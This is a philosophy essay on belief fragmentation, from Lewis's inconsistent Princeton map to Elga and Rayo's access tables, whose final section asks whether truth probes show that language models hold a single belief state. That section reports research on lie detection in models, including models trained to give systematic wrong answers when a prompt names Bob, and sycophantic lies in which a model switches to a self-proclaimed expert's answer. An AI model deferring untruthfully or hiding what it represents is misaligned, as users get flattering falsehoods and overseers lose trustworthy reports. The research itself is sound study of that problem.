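Stalnaker saw that this reply was not enough. He considers a system of logic whose axioms he knows to express necessary truths and whose rules he knows to preserve this property. If his knowledge is closed, then for each theorem of the system, he knows that it expresses a necessary truth. But he says that he "of course" does not know this. His solution combines both ideas. His knowledge of the axioms and rules may be spread over several belief states, and he merges them by working through a proof.

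Speaks raises a problem for the metalinguistic reply that splitting doesn't solve. Suppose a pupil believes that Fermat's sentence means what it actually means. The sentence is true in every world where it has that meaning, so by closure she also believes that it is true, although she has never seen a proof. This conclusion follows from a single belief, so it can't be blocked by putting two premises in different states. Stalnaker has to deny that she has the belief about the meaning. This fits his view that people who miss a necessary truth fail to see which proposition the words express. But mathematicians worked on Fermat's sentence for centuries without knowing that it was true, and it is hard to believe that they didn't know what it meant. He could reply that they knew the meaning of each word and the rules of grammar but had not combined this knowledge in one state.

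Bjerring and Tang describe Hartry Field's objection, which concerns behaviour. One person with no mathematical training believes that a 60-degree angle can be trisected with a straightedge and compass. Another believes that a certain map needs more than four colours. Both beliefs are impossible, so no world makes either true, and both have the same content, the empty set. But the first person picks up a compass and the second picks up coloured pencils. Field doubts that different attitudes to sentences could explain this difference in behaviour, and he thinks compartments in the mind are no more promising.

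This is a serious objection, because Stalnaker defines beliefs by the actions they help to explain. A defender could say that other, possible beliefs explain which tools the two people pick up. One expects to produce a drawing with three angles that look equal, and the other expects to run out of colours. But this doesn't explain why they expect these things, and the obvious reason is the impossible belief that Stalnaker says nobody has. Schwarz adds that an appeal to sentences would not cover a Martian who reasons without knowing anything about symbols.

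Bjerring and Tang accept, for the sake of argument, that beliefs can be split and that mathematical ignorance is ignorance about sentences. They argue that agents still know far too much:

1. Take a single state in which an agent knows that a few sentences express truths. She understands these sentences and also knows some basic rules, for example that if "A" and "if A, then B" express truths, so does "B".
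2. Any sentence that follows from hers by one use of a rule expresses a truth in every world of that state. She therefore knows in that state that it does.
3. The same is true of whatever follows by a second use of a rule, and so on.
4. She therefore knows the last line of every proof that she could build from these sentences and rules, however long it is.

Some of these proofs are far too hard for ordinary people to follow, even when they start from just two sentences and use the usual rules for "not" and "if".

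If an agent never had the sentences and the rules together in one state, she might know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot there are many fountains there, and still not conclude that there are many fountains there. Ordinary people don't usually fail at such simple reasoning.

Another reply is that the agent knows the rule in general but fails to recognise one of its instances. This usually happens because someone can't make out the form of a complicated formula. But this agent understands the sentences, so Bjerring and Tang ask what else could explain her failure. They raise the same difficulty for a later theory based on Stalnaker's, which Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo set out using credence functions in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2022).

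If we split beliefs finely enough to avoid the problem of deduction, an agent may no longer have a manageable number of states. Schwarz points out that if every calculation merges two parts of what we believe, almost every mathematical belief needs its own state. He sees no reason to posit so many states except that they would solve the problem of deduction.

### The chess player who overlooks the better move

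Schwarz also gives a case that splitting seems to misdescribe. A weak chess player knows the rules and the position on the board, which together imply that move M is better than move N, but he plays N. If he has several belief states, the one that guided his choice must have lacked either the rules or the position. But he took both into account when he decided.

A commenter on Schwarz's post compared two players, Paul, who can look about thirty moves ahead, and Hanna, who can look only three. If either chose the worse move, we would say that they hadn't looked far enough ahead, not that they had forgotten a rule. Schwarz replied that this is his point. If missing a consequence always means that the premises were in different states, then Hanna failed to bring the rules and the position together.

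Limited time for calculation is a simpler explanation. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes a machine that receives two logical formulas and applies a rule to the first until it turns into the second or time runs out. The machine may show that formula 1 entails formula 2, and that formula 2 entails formula 3, but run out of time before it gets from formula 1 to formula 3. We don't need two belief states to explain this. Hanna may also have only one, and reach a limit on how many moves she can calculate.

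Stalnaker accepts explanations of this kind. In 1991 he attributed our lack of logical omniscience to limits on computation. Later he noted that his odd-or-even machine also carries information about whether each of its numbers is prime but can't use it, even though a single component holds each number. If splitting is only one reason people miss consequences, he can agree with Schwarz about the chess player, but he can't infer a second state from a missed consequence alone. Marta may have one body of information and not have worked out what the rain means for the match.

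To show that an agent has two states, we need behaviour that fits each state as a whole, including what follows from the beliefs in it. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* applies this test to Lewis. In one of his supposed states, Nassau Street runs east–west and the railroad is parallel to it, so by closure he also believes in that state that the railroad doesn't run north–south. If he has this state, he must be disposed to act on that belief in some situation. If he would always have walked north or south to follow the tracks and would never have denied that they ran that way, the better explanation is that he had not worked out what his beliefs implied. But if he would have drawn the tracks running east–west when asked to sketch the area around Nassau Street, that would be evidence of a second state.

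## What separates one belief state from another

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis describes having three inconsistent beliefs about the street and the tracks in Princeton. In a single belief state closed under logical consequence, they would have led him to believe everything. He explains that this didn't happen because different parts of what he believed came into play in different situations, and he never used all three beliefs at once.

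Lewis counts something as true according to a person's beliefs if it is true according to at least one of her belief states. Each of Lewis's own three beliefs counts, but their conjunction doesn't, because no state contains all three. Only inferences from a single premise are always safe, since any state that contains the premise also contains the conclusion. Lewis also allows a stricter standard, which counts only what is true in every state. By that standard, he believed only one of the three, that the street and the tracks were parallel.

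In philosophy, fragmentation is the view that one agent has several belief states at once. Lewis left open what separates these states, but thought it might be how the mind stores beliefs or how it uses them.

### Which map for which occasion

Egan describes how someone with Lewis's beliefs might behave. When a stranger asks which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks if he is on the train. In both places he says the street and the tracks are parallel, and he walks at right angles to get from one to the other.

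Egan argues against explaining this with a single inconsistent state that contains all three beliefs. Such a state would influence everything Lewis does in the same way, and it isn't clear which actions would satisfy a desire if a contradiction were true. In each place, Lewis acts like a person with an ordinary, consistent map. He doesn't choose directions at random or study unusual geometries.

The two maps alone don't explain his behaviour either. A counterpart could have the same two maps but use the train map on the street and the street map on the train. The two men would point in different directions, although the same two sets of worlds describe them both. Egan therefore pairs each belief state with a specification of the behaviour it guides. The access condition of a piece of information is the kind of question, task or choice for which it is available to an agent.

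Specifying an access condition takes more than a time and place. In a case Egan adapts from Stalnaker, Ron plays excellent chess in the common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. His moves and his advice seem to draw on different beliefs about strategy, although he produces both at the same time.

Sometimes one state lacks a belief even though no other belief contradicts it. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a storm cut the power. The friend went upstairs to check email instead and tried to switch on the computer. When nothing happened, the friend was embarrassed, having known all along that computers need electricity. The friend could use that knowledge to answer questions about computers but not to decide what to do next.

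### A credence function for each condition

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) represent an agent with an access table, which lists the information available to the agent under each access condition. They turn this into a decision theory in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* by giving each row its own credence function. The conditions, which they call "choice conditions", can include what the agent has in mind.

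Their example is a woman trying to think of an English word that ends in MT. She knows the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but it doesn't occur to her. If someone asked whether "dreamt" was an English word ending in MT, she would say yes at once. Let D be the proposition that "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT, and let E be the proposition that some English word ends in MT. Suppose someone offers her a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if E is true. The ticket's price and payout are illustrative, since the original table has only "high" and "low" credences.

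| Choice condition | Credence in D | Credence in E | Average gain from the ticket | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dreamt" in mind | 0.98 | 0.99 | 59 cents | Buy |
| "Dreamt" not in mind | 0.05 | 0.10 | −30 cents | Refuse |

Each row obeys the probability axioms. For example, D entails E, so in every row the agent's credence in E is at least as high as her credence in D. She should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to the credence function for her present condition. If the table has only one row, this is ordinary decision theory, so the one-state view is a special case of the model.

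The table also raises a problem for Lewis's way of counting beliefs. In the second row, her credence in D is 0.05, so her credence that D is false is 0.95. If she believed whatever had a high credence in at least one row, she would believe both D and its negation. If a belief needed a high credence in every row, she wouldn't believe D at all, although she knows the word. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* therefore treats belief as a feature of the whole table. On this view, she believes D if the table predicts enough of the behaviour we would expect from someone who does. The low credence in the second row means only that she can't use the information there.

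### Competence without omniscience

Elga and Rayo also want to require people to see obvious consequences but not all consequences. This is impossible with a single credence function, because a long proof can be made of obvious steps. If the agent's credence never falls from one step to the next, it is at least as high at the end of the proof as at the start, even when it is hard to see that the start entails the end.

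Their solution is to require coherence only among the sentences the agent is attending to in a given condition. If she is attending to A and B, then in that row:

- her credence in "not A" is 1 minus her credence in A
- her credence in "A or B" is her credence in A plus her credence in B, minus her credence in "A and B"
- her credence in "A and B" is no higher than her credence in either one.

A row can break these rules for other sentences and still be a proper credence function over worlds, as long as it gives some credence to worlds where words like "and" mean something different. This draws on Stalnaker's idea that logical ignorance is partly ignorance about language.

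An example adapted from *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021) shows the limit of the requirement. A woman attending to "it is sunny" and "it is windy" must not be more confident of "it is sunny and windy" than of "it is sunny". But she need not see that "it is sunny and windy, and either it isn't sunny or the ferry is running" entails that the ferry is running.

Even local coherence can be too demanding. Suppose a card player thinking about aces and hearts is about to draw from a full deck. She has credence 4/52 that the card will be an ace, 13/52 that it will be a heart and 1/52 that it will be both. Local coherence requires her credence in "an ace or a heart" to be exactly 16/52, but many sensible players wouldn't work that out. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* credits the example to Sinan Dogramaci and accepts that a realistic model would need a less demanding notion of what is obvious.

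In the model, thinking is a series of changes to the table. Moriarty offers Watson a bet on a complicated sentence that amounts to saying it is sunny and windy but not both. The bet costs £5 and pays £100. If Watson's credence in the sentence is 0.3, the bet seems worth £25 on average. Before deciding, he examines the parts of the sentence a few at a time. Each time he sees how some parts fit together, he conditionalizes every row of his table on what he has noticed. By the end, every row gives the sentence credence 0, and he declines. The rule for choosing also applies to the decision to keep thinking, which is rational when he expects enough benefit from it.

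In this simple version, an insight reaches every row, but Egan argues that ordinary evidence often doesn't. If everything a person learned changed every belief state, the states would become more and more alike, and it would be hard to explain how they came to differ. In the power cut, the news changed what Egan's friend expected of the television but not of the computer.

### Dividing beliefs by question

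Seth Yalcin uses questions to separate beliefs. As Elga and Rayo describe his model, a person believes something relative to a question, and a question is a partition of the possible worlds into cells. Each world belongs to exactly one cell, and each cell is a complete answer to the question.

Elga and Rayo illustrate this with an example of imperfect recall. Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden. He immediately says that she lives in flat 23-H when someone mentions her name, but he can't recall her name when someone asks who lives there.

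Suppose the building has 100 flats with one resident each. The question "Which flat does Beatrice Ogden live in?" divides the worlds into 100 cells, one for each flat, and "Who lives in 23-H?" divides them into 100 cells, one for each resident. The worlds where Beatrice lives in 23-H form a cell in both partitions. Jack rules out the other 99 cells relative to the first question, but he may rule out none relative to the second. We can therefore describe what he knows, and which questions he fails to answer, without mentioning his surroundings.

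A finer question can still give a person too many beliefs. Chip knows that his security code is 107, so he can rule out 999 of the 1,000 cells for "What is the code?". The cells for the 168 primes below 1,000, including 107, make up the proposition that the code is prime, so Chip believes this proposition relative to that question. The model can at most represent him as not believing it relative to "Is the code prime?".

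Distinguishing belief states by question also misses some differences that Elga and Rayo want to capture. They describe a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder of visual recognition, who looks at a diagonal slot. She can't say how the slot is oriented or hold up a card at the same angle, but when asked to put the card through the slot, she turns it correctly as her hand approaches. All three tasks raise the same question, how the slot is oriented, with the same partition, and differ only in how she has to answer it.

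Elga and Rayo's conditions cover this case because they can include the task as well as the question. But the more a condition can include, the easier it is to find conditions that fit any behaviour.

### The objection that fragmentation explains nothing

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that talk of separate belief states only restates what it is supposed to explain. He discusses Magellan, a man who has inconsistent beliefs about two streets and gives different directions on different occasions. Fragmentation is meant to explain this through the law that a person who believes p will act as if p were true when the state containing that belief is active.

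But Norby finds nothing that makes a state active except that it is guiding the person's behaviour. In that case, the law is the tautology that she acts as if p were true when she acts as if p were true.

A defender could replace "active" with conditions that psychologists have discovered. People recall a fact more easily if they have recalled it recently or if something prompts them. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it on seeing the letters "Sal". These conditions predict behaviour, but Norby points out that we can make those predictions without mentioning separate belief states.

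Belief states may not match divisions in the mind either. According to psychological research that Norby cites, people use different memory systems for facts about animals and facts about tools. But a picture of an octopus can remind a person of facts about octopuses and not of facts about spiders, so the person could fail to combine the two sets of facts even though one system stores both.

On a weaker version of the law, a person who believes p will act as if p were true in at least some circumstances. Norby objects that this doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance. Suppose someone says that the man with the gold tooth stole a hat. A listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may talk as if it were, to keep the conversation going. She acts as if the tooth were gold in some circumstances, but she doesn't believe it.

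### Can the boundaries do any work?

Elga and Rayo agree that a table with too many conditions would be a mere list of dispositions. They want conditions fine enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. In one of their examples, a witness to a crime confidently picks out men with thin, bearded faces in identity parades, but confidently produces a sketch of a fat, beardless face when she works with a police artist.

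Suppose we observe 20 parades and 20 sketches, and she is consistent within each task. A single credence function that makes her confident about the face can fit only 20 of the 40 results. A table with a row for each result fits all 40 but can't predict the next parade. A table with two rows, one for recognising the face and one for producing it, also fits all 40, and it predicts that she will pick another thin, bearded man at the next parade. An observer can tell whether she is looking at a parade before she chooses anyone, so this prediction doesn't depend on a circular definition of "active".

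A state groups beliefs together, which matters because Norby could still object that the conditions explain everything and the states add nothing. If the witness has one state for recognising faces, then her beliefs that the man was thin and that he had a beard should appear together when she looks at photographs or passes someone in the street. Separate memory cues would give us no reason to expect that. If the beliefs do appear together in new cases, the state explains why, while a list of cues would only record that they do.

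This reply works less well for the word ending in MT. The only important difference between the two rows is whether the woman can use one fact about one word. Norby's account of memory cues explains that difference just as well, so her lapse is poor evidence of a second belief state.

There may also be independent evidence for a boundary. Elga and Rayo cite experiments on spatial layouts and prediction as evidence of fragmented mental representations. Brain damage helps explain why the agnosia patient can guide her hand but not describe what she sees. However, Norby's octopus example shows that beliefs need not divide where the brain does. Elga and Rayo don't require their rows to match parts of the mind, but other authors Egan discusses want some correspondence. Egan considers it an open and urgent question which constraint to adopt.

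The gold tooth case needs a different reply. Even in the middle of the conversation, the listener would refuse to buy the tooth for its gold, and if someone sincerely asked her whether it was gold, she would say no. Lewis on the train would bet that the tracks ran north–south and would sincerely say so. Acceptance and belief therefore do lead to different behaviour, but an observer has to look at more than how a person talks within one conversation.

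### One store that is hard to search

Many apparent boundaries between belief states may come from limits on what an agent can do with a single store of information. Elga and Rayo introduce their own view with an example that fits this explanation. Before people could look up telephone numbers online, hackers prized phone books sorted by number, because they often had a number and needed the name. An ordinary phone book was a single body of information with the same listings, but finding the name that went with a number could mean searching hundreds of pages.

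Jack can recall Beatrice's flat from her name, but not her name from her flat. The woman looking for a word that ends in MT may have the same difficulty. If her memory for words is easier to search by how they begin, she has to try many words before she reaches "dreamt". In both cases, how the person searches their knowledge is enough to explain the difficulty.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes to explain every case of limited access in this way. It defines access relative to a condition and a kind of behaviour. A system has access to a piece of information if, in that condition, it is disposed to make that behaviour depend on the information. Access then depends on how the system processes its representations and how much time and computing power it has.

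Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, calls fragmentation a "crude simplification". A person can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight. Dividing her beliefs into fragments doesn't explain this, because she could combine any two or three of those same facts. Schwarz thinks the more general problem is retrieving information in the format a task requires from a store that holds it in many formats. Retrieval may fail because the store is badly indexed or because the conversion is too hard.

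This diagnosis needs an empirical description of how the system works. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* acknowledges this but doesn't provide such a description for people. Schwarz isn't sure there is a simple, systematic one that leaves out the details of the agent's cognitive architecture.

The diagnosis also explains missing answers better than conflicting ones. A slow search could make the witness hesitate, but she answers confidently both times. Perhaps her memory holds two incompatible records of the face, and she retrieves one when she views an identity parade and the other when she describes the face. She would then have one store of information but two belief states, because a belief state is defined here by how it guides action, and no single credence function could explain both of her confident choices.

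### Tests for a second belief state

A claim that an agent has two belief states is worth making only if it can do better than pretence, changes of mind and slow retrieval. The witness shows what to check:

1. Her choices must conflict. She has to act confidently on one description of the face in parades and on an incompatible one in sketches, without receiving evidence in between that would explain the change. If she merely failed to produce a sketch, a problem with recall would be enough.
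2. Observers must be able to identify the access conditions without first seeing what she does. "When she is looking at a parade" passes this test, but "when she is acting on her belief in the beard" doesn't.
3. The beliefs in each state must appear together, along with their fairly obvious consequences, and they must predict her behaviour in new cases. If she takes the man to be thin in one photograph and fat in the next, there is no stable state for recognising faces.
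4. She must believe what she acts on. If she describes a beardless man only because the artist has asked her to imagine one, her sketch is no evidence of a second state. Sincere questions and choices with real costs can help to separate the two.
5. The conflict should survive extra time and easy reminders within each condition. If she corrects the sketch as soon as she has a minute to think, limited processing is the better explanation. It is further evidence of two states if new information about the face changes her sketches but not her choices in parades.
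6. Each additional state must improve predictions of behaviour that nobody used to draw up the table. If one state predicts all her choices in parades, an observer can't add another for parades on Tuesdays just because she once picked the wrong man on a Tuesday.

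## The one-state view of language models and what truth probes assume

An observer has to infer a person's belief states from her behavior, but with a language model, researchers can also read the activations. On the one-state view, a model has a single set of beliefs about the world, and its activations encode those beliefs whether or not it states them. A model playing Aristotle would then still represent the Earth as moving, and a good probe could detect this even while the model said that the Earth stood still.

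The idea has practical appeal because training doesn't always reward truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate human text may pick up common misconceptions, and one trained to satisfy human raters may produce errors the raters can't spot. If the model still represents the truth internally, people could read it from the activations instead of relying on the model's answers.

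### Contrast-consistent search

The method that Burns and colleagues proposed, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without telling it which statements are true. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question:

1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write two texts, x+ with the answer "Yes" and x− with the answer "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last token.
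3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This should remove the difference between the two words and leave the difference between true and false.
4. Use a probe to turn each activation into a number between 0 and 1. The numbers p(x+) and p(x−) are meant to be the probabilities that the two texts are true.
5. Adjust the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

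[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the axioms require for a proposition and its negation. But a probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to every text, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
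| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so the loss can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS got 71.2% right. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for any general preference for one answer. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

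In another test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Accuracy changed little for most models, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS remained accurate on the same model, at 83.8%. Correctly answered questions at the start had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. The gap between CCS and the model's answers is therefore not clear evidence that UnifiedQA internally represented correct answers it did not give.

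CCS assumes the model has one probability for each proposition. The loss penalizes any gap between p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), and the final answer is the average of the two. Suppose a model has credence 0.9 in a claim when reading text that affirms it and 0.3 when reading text that denies it. A probe that captured both credences would give p(x+) = 0.9 and 1 − p(x−) = 0.3. CCS would average these and report 0.6, which doesn't match the model's credence in either situation.

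A low loss doesn't confirm the assumption either. A probe could give "the Earth moves" 0.99 and its negation 0.01 in an astronomy lesson, and the reverse in a conversation with Aristotle. Its loss would be 0.0001 in both contexts. Two incompatible credence functions can each obey the probability axioms, so a coherence test can't distinguish one state from two unless it compares contexts.

### Probes that find something other than truth

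CCS also assumes that what remains after the subtraction in step 3 is mainly the difference between true and false. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that another difference may be more prominent.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found this problem when they applied CCS to Meta's LLaMA 30B. They used simple sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes achieved a very low loss, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score when researchers may choose the labelling afterwards. In two of the three layers they examined, the probe had learned to detect the word "not", giving sentences without a negation an average score of at least 0.97 and negated sentences an average below 0.04.

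Probes trained on labelled examples had a similar weakness. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, training probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, none of which were in the training data. On negated versions of such statements, they got only 37% to 41% right, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and hundreds of negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%.

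More varied training data would help, but Levinstein and Herrmann don't expect it to solve the problem. People can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and those statements tend to share other properties. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" will do as well on such data as a probe that detects truth.

Coherence can't separate the two properties either. The probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed add up to 1, because the two conditions are negations of each other. A probe for "true and commonly believed" could therefore satisfy the first term of the CCS loss perfectly.

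Even an accurate probe may not detect what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who predicts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answer. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on information from the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own forecasts. Similarly, whether a probe has detected a belief depends on how the model itself uses the information.

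The numbers from CCS aren't credences, because its loss rewards extreme probabilities. If a model's credence in a claim is 0.6, a probe that outputs 0.6 for the claim and 0.4 for its negation has a loss of 0.16, while outputting 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce the loss almost to zero. At best, CCS shows which of two answers a model favours. It can't supply the degrees of belief needed to check whether one credence function could contain them all, as in the lottery and Princeton cases.

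### The truth direction and the quirky models

Marks and Tegmark (2023) conclude in *The Geometry of Truth* that large enough models represent the truth of statements along a direction in their activations. They found this direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. To look for evidence that models use it, they asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, changed its activations along the direction, and measured how this affected the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False".

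*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a single-layer network to show one way that training to predict text could lead a network to mark statements as true or false. In the training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions of what came next. A truth direction may therefore help a model recognise what kind of text it is processing. This would be useful for prediction even if the model didn't rely on the true statements for anything else.

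Some of the best support for the one-state view comes from models that give two answers to the same question. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained each of eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, a model accepts 37 + 15 = 52 with Alice's name but 37 + 15 = 62 with Bob's, because Bob always adds one to the first digit of the sum.

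Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the true answer was also the model's answer, so a probe could have learned to detect either. In the middle layers, most probes learned to detect the truth and still favoured the right answer in Bob's prompts when the model gave the wrong one. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers from his own prompts didn't match the model's output in Alice's prompts either. In later layers, some probes did match the output.

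The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. In the hardest test, the best method learned from Alice's easiest questions and scored 0.79 on Bob's hardest ones. Probes that learned Bob's mistaken answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and probes that learned the truth from Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on hers. The best method therefore recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores. It recovered 89% of the corresponding difference when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

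The probes suggest that a quirky model has the same information about the world in both kinds of prompt, even though its answers alone make it look like an agent with two belief states. The answers conflict, an observer can predict which kind the model will give, and the mistakes follow a pattern.

But some of the 12 sets are weak evidence for this. In several, the prompt asks whether Bob *thinks* that a city is a capital, so the model can report Bob's mistaken opinion without taking it to be true. In the addition problems, the model may have to work out the real sum before it can find Bob's answer. Neither explanation applies when the task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Bob answers "contradict" whenever the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never", which a model could check without working out the right answer. The best method still recovered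 86% of the difference on this task.

The result doesn't yet show that the model believes the right answer when it replies to Bob. As with Stalnaker's odd-or-even machine, information that a probe finds counts as a belief only if it can guide what the model does.

### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein make such guidance one of four requirements in their next paper. According to Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, an internal representation is more like a belief the better it satisfies each of these:

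- **Accuracy.** What a probe reads from the representation is mostly true for questions on which the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** The readings are consistent with one another, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and don't change when a sentence is rephrased.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on the representation in the way one relies on a belief when it works out what to write.

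In their example of use, someone about to go out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation. The test is harder to apply in general, because a model may use the same belief to inform one person and mislead another.

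Uniformity bears most directly on the number of belief states. Herrmann and Levinstein say it is a reasonable requirement "if we are looking for a single, unified belief-representation". They are right, given that aim. People want to read a model's beliefs about questions they can't answer themselves, such as which job applicant will do well. A probe that works only for cities can't help with this, but if a probe works for every subject they can check, they have some reason to trust it on subjects they can't.

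But they present uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, one that makes a representation useful to the people who study it. They allow that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way, and so have beliefs in some sense without a single representation of them. They add that better methods could let researchers read a scattered representation uniformly, for example by predicting which layer to examine for each kind of sentence.

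Uniformity can't establish that a model has one belief state. It is what researchers need if they want a single way of reading beliefs, but a model's beliefs might all work together without there being a single way to read them. Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity in the work of Marks and Tegmark, where statements that a city is in a country and statements that it is not sometimes had different truth directions. One explanation Marks and Tegmark considered was that models represent the truth of each type of statement separately.

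### Directions that differ from task to task

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found much larger differences between tasks. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer to a question was correct, using seven sets of questions that included general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked fairly well on other general-knowledge sets. Most other probes did much worse outside the task they were trained on.

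The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. For most pairs of tasks it was below 0.5. For each task, a direction built as a weighted sum of the other six tasks' directions did worse than a probe trained on the task itself. So did a probe trained on the other six tasks together.

These findings are evidence against a universal detector of wrong answers. They are weaker evidence about belief, because the probes classified the model's own answers rather than statements it read. A model can get a history question wrong because it lacks a fact, and a mathematics problem wrong because it makes a mistake partway through a calculation. These errors could appear differently in the activations even if the model had only one belief state.

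Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a probe can transfer poorly even if a general truth direction exists, because a probe trained on one subject may find a mixture of that direction and one that works only for that subject. They tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. "A triangle has three sides" is definitional, and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is fictional. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

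The probes failed on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again after a user had claimed expertise in the subject and stated a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five types of truth scored only about 0.55 at distinguishing these answers from ones the model had kept. But a probe trained on all the data, including the sycophantic answers, did well on every set.

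Ying and colleagues also removed the general directions from the activations and isolated directions that worked for one subject but performed close to chance on the others. They conclude that general directions, specific directions and directions of intermediate generality coexist. Azizian and colleagues' results fit this conclusion better than the two papers' titles suggest, because a single probe they trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the separate probes.

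Ying and colleagues also question the use of ordinary cosine similarity. The activations they studied have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100 of them, and differences in the remaining dimensions hardly affect how a probe classifies statements. When they gave more weight to the dimensions that vary most, the similarity of two probes' directions explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Two probes can therefore have nearly perpendicular directions and still classify statements in much the same way.

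Still, the direction that works everywhere may not be a truth direction. One of the sets contains true and false statements that come after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues label the true ones as lies because the user expects false statements. A probe that succeeds on both this set and ordinary statements must classify the same true sentence as dishonest in one case and honest in the other, so it can't be detecting only whether the model takes the sentence to be true.

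The sycophantic answers are possibly sincere. The opinion of someone with a doctorate in mathematics is evidence about a mathematical question, and a model might change its credence in response. A truth probe would then have no lie to detect, and the probe trained on all the data could be detecting that the model had deferred to the user. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the model still relied on its original answer for some other purpose.

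Ying and colleagues also tested for use, on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They changed its activations along each direction and measured how many times more probable the right answer to a factual question was than a wrong one. Changes along the specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while changes along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. By the requirement of use, the specific directions are therefore somewhat better candidates for carrying belief, at least about the facts in these questions. However, the effects are small, and Ying and colleagues note that the interventions changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. The general direction may also have lowered the ratio because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy.

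The direction a probe finds also depends on the layer, the difficulty of the question and the wording of the prompt. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this in four models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In one model, they trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated sentences. The probes got the negated sentences almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but classified them well by the middle layers. Some failures with negation therefore come from probing the wrong layer. This may not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since they used a different model and probed layers near the end.

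Probes also failed on harder questions. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a certain country. On lists of five cities, it scored only 0.57, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. The activations contained some information about whether the longer statements were true, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones.

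When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the direction for the same statements without the question. In both cases, a probe could separate the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly. It is more plausible that the model has one opinion about where Paris is, and that adding the question changes how its activations represent that opinion. A change in the truth direction therefore does not by itself show a second belief state.

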